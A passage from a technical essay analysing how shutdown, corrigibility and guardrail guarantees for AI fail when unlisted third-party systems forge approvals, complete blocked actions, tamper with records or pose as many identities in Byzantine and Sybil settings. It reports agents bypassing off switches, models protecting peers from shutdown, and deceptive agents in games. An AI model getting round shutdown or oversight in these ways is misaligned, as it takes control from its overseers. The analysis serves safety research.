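Suppose that the human always answers and the machine always obeys, but another system completes the machine's unfinished action in a fraction c of the cases where the machine is off. The good actions still contribute 6, and the harmful ones that the human tried to stop now subtract 4c, so waiting is worth 6 − 4c. Switching itself off at once is worth 2c to the machine, which is less than 6 − 4c unless c is 1. These figures are the same as for the forged "go".

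| Share of cases with interference (t or c) | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once | Chance of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4% |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 36% |

All of this can happen even if the machine has no information about the third system. In that case, it assigns waiting a value of 6 and has an even stronger incentive to wait. Its log will also look normal, showing an approval in the first case and a successful shutdown in the second.

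The harm grows in proportion to the interference, so a little interference weakens the guarantee only slightly for a single decision. Over many decisions, even a small t matters. If t is 1% and the machine faces 100 independent decisions like this one, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 33%.

### When a third system removes the reason to wait

A system that always says "go" is the mild case, because its answers never leave the machine worse off than acting at once. A system that approves harmful actions and stops good ones makes waiting worth −4 whenever it answers. The average is then 6 − 10t, which falls below 2 once t exceeds 0.4, so a machine with this information would bypass the human.

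A helpful system can have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say an important limitation is that the human is the machine's only source of information about U. Suppose the human stops a good action by mistake 10% of the time, which lowers the value of waiting to 5.4. Suppose also that an honest outside system, which has studied the human's preferences, tells the machine whether the action is good and is right 90% of the time. The machine then does best to bypass its off switch and act at once when the outside system approves, and to wait otherwise. This policy is worth 5.54, but the harmful action happens 4% of the time.

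### Incentives and outcomes

The off-switch theorem is a guarantee about incentives. It establishes which move is best for one machine, but it doesn't limit how often the harm happens, whoever causes it, as a guarantee about outcomes would. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that a machine can be corrigible (accept correction and shutdown) without being beneficial on average, and can be beneficial on average without being corrigible.

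In the example, a machine that always acts at once bypasses the human and is still worth 2 on average. If the action were good with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, a machine that always waited for a human who approved everything would be corrigible but would lose 2 on average.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley that concerns only an agent's incentives. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g, or it can act to lower or raise that probability. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. Other people and machines enter the model only through g, so if an unlisted system starts guarding the button, g falls but the theorem still holds. Thorstad objects instead that such results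 need substantial further assumptions before they support arguments about catastrophe.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a result about outcomes. The human benefits on average, or at least doesn't lose, if three conditions hold:

- Obedience: the machine shuts down when asked.
- Vigilance: the human asks whenever letting the machine continue would be worse than stopping it.
- Caution: stopping the machine does no harm on average.

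Shutdown here includes any subagents that the machine created, but not anyone else's agents. A third system can affect the result only by violating one of the theorem's conditions, in which case the theorem is still true but the operator can no longer apply it. A forged "go" violates the vigilance condition, because the machine receives a "go" when it should receive a "stop". A system that finishes work after a shutdown can violate the caution condition. If it finishes only harmful actions, shutting the machine down causes an average loss of 4c in the example.

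Even where it applies, a guarantee of average benefit is weak. With t at 50%, waiting is still worth 4 to the human, but the harmful action happens in one case out of five.

### Another agent modelled as a coin flip

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. The game still has two players, but one of the paper's examples includes a third agent. In it, an assistant that has to delete some files asks another agent to write the code. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the human knows which version is running.

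Code that matches has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, while new code on the old version crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5. If the assistant always waits, the best possible average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant sometimes does best by bypassing a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can even make the assistant defer less.

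The agent that writes the code is represented only by a probability of one half, but in reality it might have aims of its own. If the agent can make harmful code pass the assistant's check as old code, the assistant will run that code without asking anyone.

### Nayebi's five rewards

Nayebi gives the assistant five separate rewards for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi weights them so that success at the task can never make up for a loss on safety, and proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, even if the human is irrational.

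If a third system gives every answer (t = 1), the machine in the off-switch game gains nothing by waiting. Nayebi's assistant still waits, because its reward for waiting doesn't depend on who answers. In the example, the harmful action then happens 40% of the time, as often as with no off switch.

A second theorem allows for imperfect training. The chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in its learned rewards and in its planning, and C depends on the weights. With forged approvals, the chance of the harmful action in the example is at most Cε + 0.4t, and better training can reduce ε but not t.

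A third theorem covers many rounds and any sub-agents that the assistant creates, which must inherit the same five rewards. The model contains an explicit list of active sub-agents, but other people's agents can appear only as part of the environment. The published conditions can hold together only if the assistant values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, stresses that the chance of failure grows only linearly with the error. That is true, but under these conditions the bound on that chance also grows more than ninefold with each additional round. A commenter on the summary objected that ranking goals in this way requires a short-sighted agent. Nayebi replied that the safety rewards are one-step tests, so the future doesn't affect them.

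The original definition of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, also required the machine to repair a broken shutdown switch or at least report it. Nayebi's version omits this requirement, which would help if another system had disabled the switch. Taken literally, the second reward penalises any change in the chance that shutdown works, so it would penalise the assistant as much for repairing the switch as for breaking it.

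Nayebi also shows that the assistant benefits the human on average, but this step relies on Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, so it is exposed to third systems in the same way. If an outsider rewrites the assistant, no general procedure can decide whether the new version will ever misbehave, though checking its behavior over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

### Several humans or several machines

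Some models include more participants, but each has to be in the model from the start. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies only one robot, which serves any number of humans who may misrepresent what they want in order to influence it.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two machines that each choose between acting and asking a human. A more rational human makes the machines more willing to ask if their interests can't conflict, but can make them less willing if their interests might. In another version, a defending machine faces one or more adversaries, and the human has seen the adversaries' moves. A defender that trusts the human completely asks whenever it is unsure of the relevant payoffs. Each adversary adds terms to the defender's calculation, and the defender needs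 a belief about how each one plays. An adversary that nobody listed adds no terms, and the human may not have seen its move.

Guarantees for single machines may also not hold for a group. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined safe interruptibility for one learning machine as the requirement that interruptions during training should not change what it finally learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and when it snows Adam can't brake safely. This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safe for one learner.

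El Mhamdi and colleagues offer two fixes: either every machine sees what all the others do, or each can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience. A car outside the scheme doesn't signal when it is interrupted, so the others would keep learning from its interruptions. This would damage their incentives even if the unlisted car forged nothing.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it switches itself off if it becomes powerful enough to escape its limits. Other AI systems complicate this. The AI might first create new ones to make sure that its shutdown succeeds. If it uses functional decision theory, it might also help similar AIs to shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it. Conitzer suggests that the goal could be to shut down "without outside help from other AIs". The goal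 would then not have to name those AIs, but the machine would have to recognise them.

A second machine might also work against the shutdown of the first. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study that Fortune (2026) attributes to researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, every model tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to.

### What an operator may infer

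These theorems are about incentives and were never meant to cover third parties, so leaving third parties out isn't a flaw in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their game as an abstract model, like the prisoner's dilemma, and it answers the question they asked. The theorems are useful to an operator, who would otherwise have to defend the off switch against the machine it controls.

If this machine matches the model, the operator can infer that it has no reason to resist the human's decision, but not that "stop" prevents the action. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) similarly argues that limited tests of individual agents don't establish that anyone can correct the system as a whole.

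The operator can infer the outcome from the incentive only if each "go" really comes from the human and nothing else can carry out the action. Secure approvals and limits on who has permission to act can support these two premises without a list of the world's AI systems. These safeguards don't have to be perfect. If the operator can hold forged approvals and completions of the action by anything else to 1% each, the harmful action in the example happens in at most 0.8% of cases, however many unlisted systems are trying.

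## Guarantees that cover only the types of agent the designer considered

The off-switch theorems have a fixed set of players, so they can't cover a machine that joins later. A designer can cover newcomers without naming them by describing how they might behave. For example, a designer might argue that a purchasing agent is safe by assuming that every seller's agent quotes either its true price or up to 20% more. The argument still holds however many new sellers join, as long as they all fit that description, but it fails if even one seller takes the money and delivers nothing.

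In a learning system, the list of types is usually a prior, which is a set of hypotheses with a probability for each before any data arrive. A Bayesian agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For such an agent, realizability means the prior gives a probability above zero to what the other agents actually do. Otherwise the agent can never learn it, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

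### The grain of truth

Game theorists say that a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives at least a small positive weight to the other players' actual behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 for games that the same players repeat forever. They proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth and every player acts optimally given its own beliefs, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

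The prior weight on the correct hypothesis, or "grain of truth", can be very small and still limit the agent's prediction error. If that weight is w, the agent gives any sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the correct hypothesis gives it. On a logarithmic score, the agent therefore falls behind the correct hypothesis by at most ln(1/w) in total, however long the game lasts. That limit is about 4.6 if w is 1% and 20.7 if w is one in a billion, but there is no limit if w is zero.

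Making sure that w is above zero is hard because the other players are also learning. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Given these beliefs, the best plan is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever. That plan is one of the strategies they consider, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth, and the two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

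Suppose the designer now adds tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player that has defected may want to try cooperating again, in case the other player is using tit-for-tat and will follow. No strategy on the list does this. Adding tit-for-tat therefore makes the list incomplete, because the players' own best behaviour is no longer on it.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his results as four conditions that no list can meet together in games like matching pennies:

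- The players learn to predict each other.
- The list still works after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Every randomised strategy on the list has a deterministic counterpart there, which takes only actions that the randomised one takes reasonably often.
- Each player always has a nearly best response on the list.

### A list that contains every program

Leike and colleagues solved this problem by dropping the condition about deterministic counterparts. Their list contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, together with the best responses to beliefs about that list. Programs that simulate each other would otherwise fall into an infinite regress, so every player is given a reflective oracle, an idealised device unrelated to question-answering AI. A program can use the oracle to check whether some program's chance of producing a given output is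 above a given number. If the chance equals that number, the oracle may answer at random.

The device's freedom to answer at random prevents paradoxes. A program could query the device about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the device answers at random, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

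The 2016 proof covered players that use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting on it for a while and then picking again. Wyeth and colleagues add a proof for ordinary Bayesian players in known repeated games. Players that use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium even if they don't know at first that they have opponents. This seems to remove the operator's need to list other AI systems, since every AI agent is a program.

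A computer can only approximate these players, and no one can ever tell how close the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one reflective oracle, although they think the assumption might suit members of a common culture.

Even a perfect version would protect the operator only in the long run. Leike and colleagues note that in some environments a single wrong action causes a permanent loss. An ordinary Bayesian agent may avoid actions that seem dangerous and never learn whether they are, while Thompson sampling learns by trying them. An operator can't safely test whether a counterparty is a thief by giving it access to the account. An equilibrium isn't necessarily safe either. Sellers' agents that keep prices high together may be in equilibrium at their customers' expense.

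*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. Two identical agents can then cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, and a universe of similar agents is simpler to describe than one of dissimilar agents. These agents therefore expect others to resemble them and initially give less weight to an unlisted system with an unusual design. This solution to the prediction problem also encourages acausal trade, which some operators may want to prevent.

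### The Bayesian harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition to limit harm directly. It studies a guardrail, software that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. The paper illustrates this with a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the guardrail adopts the prediction of whichever member expects the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger. It can ignore members whose theories the data have made very improbable.

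Formally, the guardrail ranks its theories from most to least probable given the data Z. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let i* be the true theory, P(i*) its prior probability and δ an acceptable chance of failure. If α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | i*, Z) ≤ the largest P(harm | i, Z) among the theories i that the guardrail keeps,

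at every moment and for every proposed action.

The proof depends on how far the true theory's probability can fall. The reciprocal of that probability never rises on average, so the chance that the probability ever drops below δ · P(i*) is at most δ. If it never does, it stays above α, and the guardrail keeps the true theory. The argument doesn't require independent observations, which is important because other agents react to what has already happened. (With independent observations, a simpler version needs only one suitably cautious theory, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.)

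For example, a guardrail might consider three theories about the company account before approving a purchase:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the purchase overdraws the account |
|---|---|---|
| No other agent pays from the account | 90% | 1% |
| Another agent pays and records every payment | 9% | 2% |
| Another agent pays without recording anything | 1% | 90% |

Averaged over the theories, the chance of an overdraft is about 2%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit that used the average would allow the purchase. With α = 0.0004, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories, uses the highest estimate, 90%, and blocks the purchase. If δ is 5%, the theorem covers the third theory as long as its prior probability was above 0.8%.

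If the designer never thought of an agent that pays without recording anything, the third row is missing. The guardrail correctly calculates the chance of an overdraft under each remaining theory. The highest is 2%, so it allows the purchase even if the true chance is 90%.

### When the true theory is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, argues that a missing true theory "voids the guarantee entirely" and leaves no approximately correct fallback. This is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent, the probabilities concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. But the post is right about harm, because a theory can predict the data well and still be badly wrong about a danger that hasn't appeared yet. Until the unrecorded agent makes its first payment, the data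 may give no reason to doubt the other two theories.

The post also objects that checking realizability amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. For other AI agents, this would mean knowing how every agent the system might encounter behaves. A designer could instead add a deliberately pessimistic theory, in which outsiders do whatever damage their access allows. As long as the data don't make that theory too improbable, it protects against agents nobody has imagined. But the guardrail may then block every purchase. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of overcaution an open problem, since a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful.

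The trade-off appeared in an experiment where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and an option "exploded" if its reward was too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, so the agent often died. The true theory was always among those the guardrail considered, so the experiment didn't test what happens when that theory is missing.

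An unlisted agent can also interfere with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when harm is recorded. The two make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the records, and then the data favour the wrong theory. If tampering is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can try to block its own agent's first attempt. But it monitors only that agent's actions, so it can't stop an outsider from deleting records.

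Bengio and colleagues address the problem in their newer safety theorem for Scientist AI, the predictor without goals of its own. They measure harm by what one could reasonably expect given the prior and the data, not by what actually happens. The theorem doesn't require the prior to contain the truth, but it also doesn't establish that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. If nothing in the data suggests that another company's agent exists, the theorem doesn't cover the damage that agent causes.

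An agent can also ask for help when a situation seems new. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent does this by handing control to a trusted mentor. It needs to do so for safety only a constant number of times, and the share of its time spent learning from the mentor shrinks. But the performance guarantee still depends on the prior weight of the true environment, and the mentor has to know how to deal with an agent the designer didn't consider.

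### Replacing a probability with a range

A designer who can't say how likely an unknown agent is to interfere may still be able to give a range. Suppose a purchasing agent can choose between a regular supplier, whose deals are always worth 20 euros to the company, and an open marketplace, where a deal is worth 100 euros if nobody interferes and costs the company 200 if somebody does. If p is the chance of interference, a marketplace deal is worth 100 − 300p euros on average. An agent that assumes p is 5% expects 85 euros and chooses the marketplace. An agent given only a range of 0 to 30% plans for the worst case, where the average is 10 euros, and chooses the regular supplier.

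Such a range is a simple example of a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that together represent one belief. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case follows from natural axioms about preferences. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on this idea. In its full version, the agent also tracks value from outcomes that observation has ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

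*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets each hypothesis assign a set of distributions to every action. In each round, the environment may pick any distribution from the set, and it may use the history so far to pick the most damaging one. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot has precise probabilities for how objects move but only a set of probabilities for what people do. Realizability then requires only that some hypothesis always includes the actual distribution in its set. The designer has to set limits on what an unlisted agent can do but doesn't have to describe that agent.

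In the marketplace example, the damage grows gradually with errors in those limits. Suppose the designer assumes that p is at most 20%, so the worst-case average is 40 euros and the agent uses the marketplace. If p is actually 20% plus e, the average result falls short of 40 euros by 300e euros. This graceful degradation applies only to errors in the probability. If an unlisted agent finds a way to cost the company 5,000 euros per deal, the figure of 300 no longer applies.

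### What worst-case reasoning gives up

Appel and Kosoy measure an algorithm by its regret, the gap between what it earns and the best result it could have guaranteed in the worst case. By this measure, an agent that expects p to be anywhere up to 30% has no regret if it always uses the regular supplier, even if nobody ever interferes and its caution costs it 80 euros per purchase. They avoid comparing the algorithm with the best action in hindsight because, in some environments, that kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

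The agent doesn't have to stay this cautious if its hypotheses also include a narrower range that is correct. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis will then do about as well as the narrower range allows. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) leaves open when this kind of learner can run efficiently.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured how much an agent loses by being cautious. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. In a "risky" world, the option that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a fixed estimate of how likely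 a risky world is, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats safe and risky worlds as possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Regret here means the expected loss compared with the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
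| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each wrong choice there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 wrong choices. The infra-Bayesian agent gave up nearly all the benefit of the better option to avoid a trap that was usually absent.

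The Bayesian agent that failed had a grain of truth, because its prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. That is enough for it to learn to predict well by the logarithmic measure. But the clearest evidence of the trap was the catastrophe. A small positive weight on dangerous types of agent is therefore not enough for an operator when the first encounter can do most of the damage.

Both kinds of agent in the experiment had hypotheses that included the trap, and the experiment compares ways of weighting that danger. If no hypothesis had included the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent would have had no reason to avoid it either. Aryal and colleagues tested the method only on very small problems and leave scaling it up to future work.

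### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Since nobody can write down a prior over all possible agents, developers test their systems with a sample of partners and hope that the sample is representative. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released a test suite for this purpose, Melting Pot, in 2021. Researchers train a group of agents on a multiplayer game and then place some of them among background agents they have never met. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. The designers chose the background agents, so a good score shows that a system copes with unfamiliar individuals of the kinds the designers thought to include.

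The drop in performance can be severe even when the newcomers are very similar to the system under test. In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately must cooperate when they first meet. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied this in 2020 with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and the maximum score is 25. Agents from one leading training method scored about 24 with their usual partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same method. Each pair had developed private conventions, such as what a hint of a certain colour means. When the researchers shuffled the colours during training to prevent such conventions, the score with unfamiliar partners rose to about 15.

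Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can join teammates it has never practised with. In the open version, teammates also come and go during the task. But "open" often means only that the teammates present can change. If an experiment draws every teammate from a fixed set of types, adding teammates doesn't introduce any new types.

Language-model agents share a language and don't need to invent conventions, but they are vulnerable to partners with hostile aims. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes two examples. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, where players try to identify hidden enemies, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to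 a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues think that training models to be cooperative makes them more vulnerable. An agent that performs well with honest partners may therefore be badly prepared for dishonest ones.

In the report, published in August 2026, Reid and colleagues advise simulating a range of plausible counterparties when the real ones are unknown or unavailable for joint tests. These could include other instances of the operator's own agent. They acknowledge that such tests are less realistic than joint ones, and that the results depend strongly on the operator's assumptions about how other organisations build and configure their agents. The Hanabi result is a reason to be especially careful with copies of the operator's own agent, since they may share habits that no outsider has.

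The number of simulated counterparties also limits what a test can establish. Suppose an operator's agent handles 60 randomly generated counterparties without a failure. If 5% of the counterparties the simulator can generate would cause a failure, the agent would still pass all 60 trials about 5% of the time (0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046). The operator can therefore rule out failure rates above about 5% with reasonable confidence, but only for counterparties like the simulated ones. If a fifth of real counterparties are of another kind, up to 24% of all encounters could still fail (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%).

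### Estimating how much the list leaves out

Statisticians have a way to estimate how often something unlisted will turn up. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose an operator has recorded 10,000 encounters with other agents and sorted them by type, and 300 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of further encounters that will involve an unseen type is

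(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of encounters) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%.

If an encounter picked at random from the 10,000 had come last, it would have introduced a new type only if its type appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 300 of them. If the order of the encounters carries no information, the next encounter therefore has about a 3% chance of introducing a new type.

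This lets a designer measure how incomplete a list is without knowing what is missing. At a rate of 3%, the chance of meeting at least one unseen type in the next 100 encounters is about 95%. If one encounter can cost at most 2,000 euros, unseen types add at most 60 euros per encounter to the average loss. But the estimate doesn't show how many types are missing, since the 3% could consist of a few dozen or many thousands. It also doesn't show what an unseen type will do. A designer could reserve 3% of the prior for "something else", but a Bayesian guardrail can't use that hypothesis without some account of the harm involved.

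The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the operator sorts agents only by the company that made the underlying model, every type may appear more than once, which makes the estimate zero. If every difference in instructions or software version makes a new type, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. For a safety argument, two agents should count as the same type only if the protected system can safely treat them alike, and the operator may not know in advance whether it can.

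The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same population as past ones, so it becomes unreliable as the population grows. Suppose a company releases a new shopping agent that soon accounts for 20% of encounters, while the mix of other agents stays the same. The share of encounters with types missing from the old record is then 20% plus 3% of the remaining 80%, or 22.4%, over seven times the estimate. The operator can reduce this error by using only recent encounters, but no record can include agents that have not yet been released.

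Adversaries cause a worse problem, because they choose when to appear. An attacker can stay away while the operator collects data and arrive when a large payment is due. It can also behave like a familiar type until then, so that the record counts it as one. Reid and colleagues warn that a hostile counterparty can easily manipulate the evidence from its past behaviour. An attacker can also lower the estimate directly. If it sends 5,000 fake agents, each of a different type, and each makes two harmless visits, the record grows to 20,000 encounters but still has 300 types that appear once. The estimate falls from 3% to 1.5%, even though half of the recorded encounters are now with the attacker.

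## Guarantees that depend on how many participants there are

Many systems consult several participants for protection, on the assumption that most of them are honest. This protection fails if one party can supply most of the participants. An attacker that can pass as 5,000 agents can therefore defeat both a statistical estimate and this kind of protection.

The approach comes from distributed computing, the study of machines that work together over a network. Since the early 1980s, researchers in the field have designed systems that assume a limit on how many machines misbehave, rather than trusting particular machines. An operator can rely on such a limit without knowing which participants are bad, but must know that the participants are separate from one another.

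### The one-third limit

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some are traitors, who may tell different colleagues different things. Engineers now call any such arbitrary misbehaviour by a machine a Byzantine fault. The paper proves that n generals can cope with f traitors only if

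n ≥ 3f + 1,

and gives a procedure that works whenever this holds.

The difficulty already appears with three generals and one traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant falsely tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first must still attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The first lieutenant receives the same messages as before, so he attacks. By the same reasoning the second retreats, and two loyal generals have done opposite things. Adding a fourth general solves the problem for one traitor, because each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority. Six generals still can't handle two traitors, because if they could, three generals could handle one by each simulating two of the six.

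The same limit applies when members vote. Suppose several companies' agents keep a shared ledger of payments, and each entry needs q votes. The group must be able to decide even if its f faulty members stay silent, so q can be at most n − f. An honest member votes for only one of two conflicting entries, but a faulty member may vote for both. The two entries can therefore receive up to (n − f) + 2f = n + f votes in total, and 2q must exceed this number to prevent both from passing. Setting q to its maximum, n − f, gives n > 3f. In a group of ten with three faulty members, for example, each entry needs seven votes, so two conflicting entries would need fourteen, but the members can cast at most thirteen.

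For an operator, this is a large improvement on a list of trusted agents, because nobody has to know which members are faulty or whether they crashed, lied or took orders from an intruder. But the limit protects only the group's decisions. An agent outside the group that has the account's password can still make payments without asking anyone.

### Eight participants under eleven names

Suppose seven honest companies each register one agent to keep the ledger, and an attacker registers four. A group of eleven can tolerate three faulty members, but this one has four. The honest members calculated the limit correctly, but they counted the agents instead of the eight parties that control them. A group of eight can tolerate two faulty members, so it could have tolerated the attacker if each party had registered only one agent.

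If they follow the rule for eleven members, each entry needs eight votes, and the attacker can block every payment by withholding its four votes. If they lower the requirement to seven, the attacker can show one entry to three honest members and a conflicting entry to the other four. The attacker then adds its four votes to each entry, so the entries get seven and eight votes and both pass.

The attacker can do neither of these things with three identities, but a fourth lets it do one or the other. In general, it needs at least half as many identities as there are honest members, so if two more honest companies are recruited, it has to register only one more identity.

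The 1982 procedure avoids this problem by assuming that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Lamport and colleagues note that in practice this means fixed lines between the machines. An attacker can't easily add four machines to a rack that somebody else has wired, but may be able to create new names on the internet for free.

Digital signatures offer limited help. If nobody can forge a signature and messages arrive within a known time, the generals can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. But a signature identifies a key, and one party can hold many keys. If the generals settle their plan by majority vote, an attacker with eight keys outvotes seven honest generals. Signatures also don't remove the one-third limit when messages may be delayed for an unknown time.

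Members don't need to know the size of the group. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures*, give procedures that work when nobody knows n or f. Each member counts those it has heard from so far and accepts a message once two thirds of them have repeated it. Faulty members may reveal themselves to some members and not others, so honest members may never agree on the total. The procedures still work if n > 3f, every participant has exactly one identifier and the members exchange messages in regular rounds. The guarantee therefore depends on each participant having one identifier, and a complete list is only one way to ensure that.

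Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove in *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) that if participants can create identities freely and nothing else limits them, no procedure can guarantee agreement when any fixed share of participants, however small, may be faulty. In the proof, a faulty participant invents a group of honest members as large as the real one. A real member sees two groups that want different outcomes and can't tell which is real. The result holds even if the set of real participants is known and messages arrive promptly, because members still can't match identities to participants.

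### Douceur's conditions

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asks whether participants could do that matching themselves. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate participants. A participant can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, its own tests or other participants. Douceur shows that the last two sources achieve little without a trusted agency.

A member can test strangers by giving each one a task that a single machine could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a puzzle or storing a large file. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the members test strangers one after another, even a weak attacker can pass as any number of participants, since it can reuse the same machine for every test.

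Members could also accept newcomers whom enough existing members vouch for. But once the attackers have enough accepted identities to meet that requirement, those identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others. From these results Douceur derives three conditions that a group without a trusted agency must meet:

- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- Everyone tests all newcomers at the same time, across the whole system.
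- The number of vouchers a newcomer needs is greater than the number of faulty participants.

Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems, and AI agents make the first even harder to meet. A puzzle easy enough for an agent on a laptop would hardly slow down a company with a data centre. Even if each attacker can pass as only four participants, a group that can tolerate faults in just under a third of its names can tolerate them in just under a ninth of its real participants.

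Some systems implicitly rely on a trusted agency. One of Douceur's examples is a file-storage system that identified each machine partly by its internet address, which worked only because a central body controlled the supply of addresses. A planned privacy feature that let machines change their addresses would have removed much of that control. The feature's designers had no reason to think it would affect a storage system's security.

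An open agency isn't a complete answer either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the agency also has to find and cancel stolen certificates.

### False names in an auction

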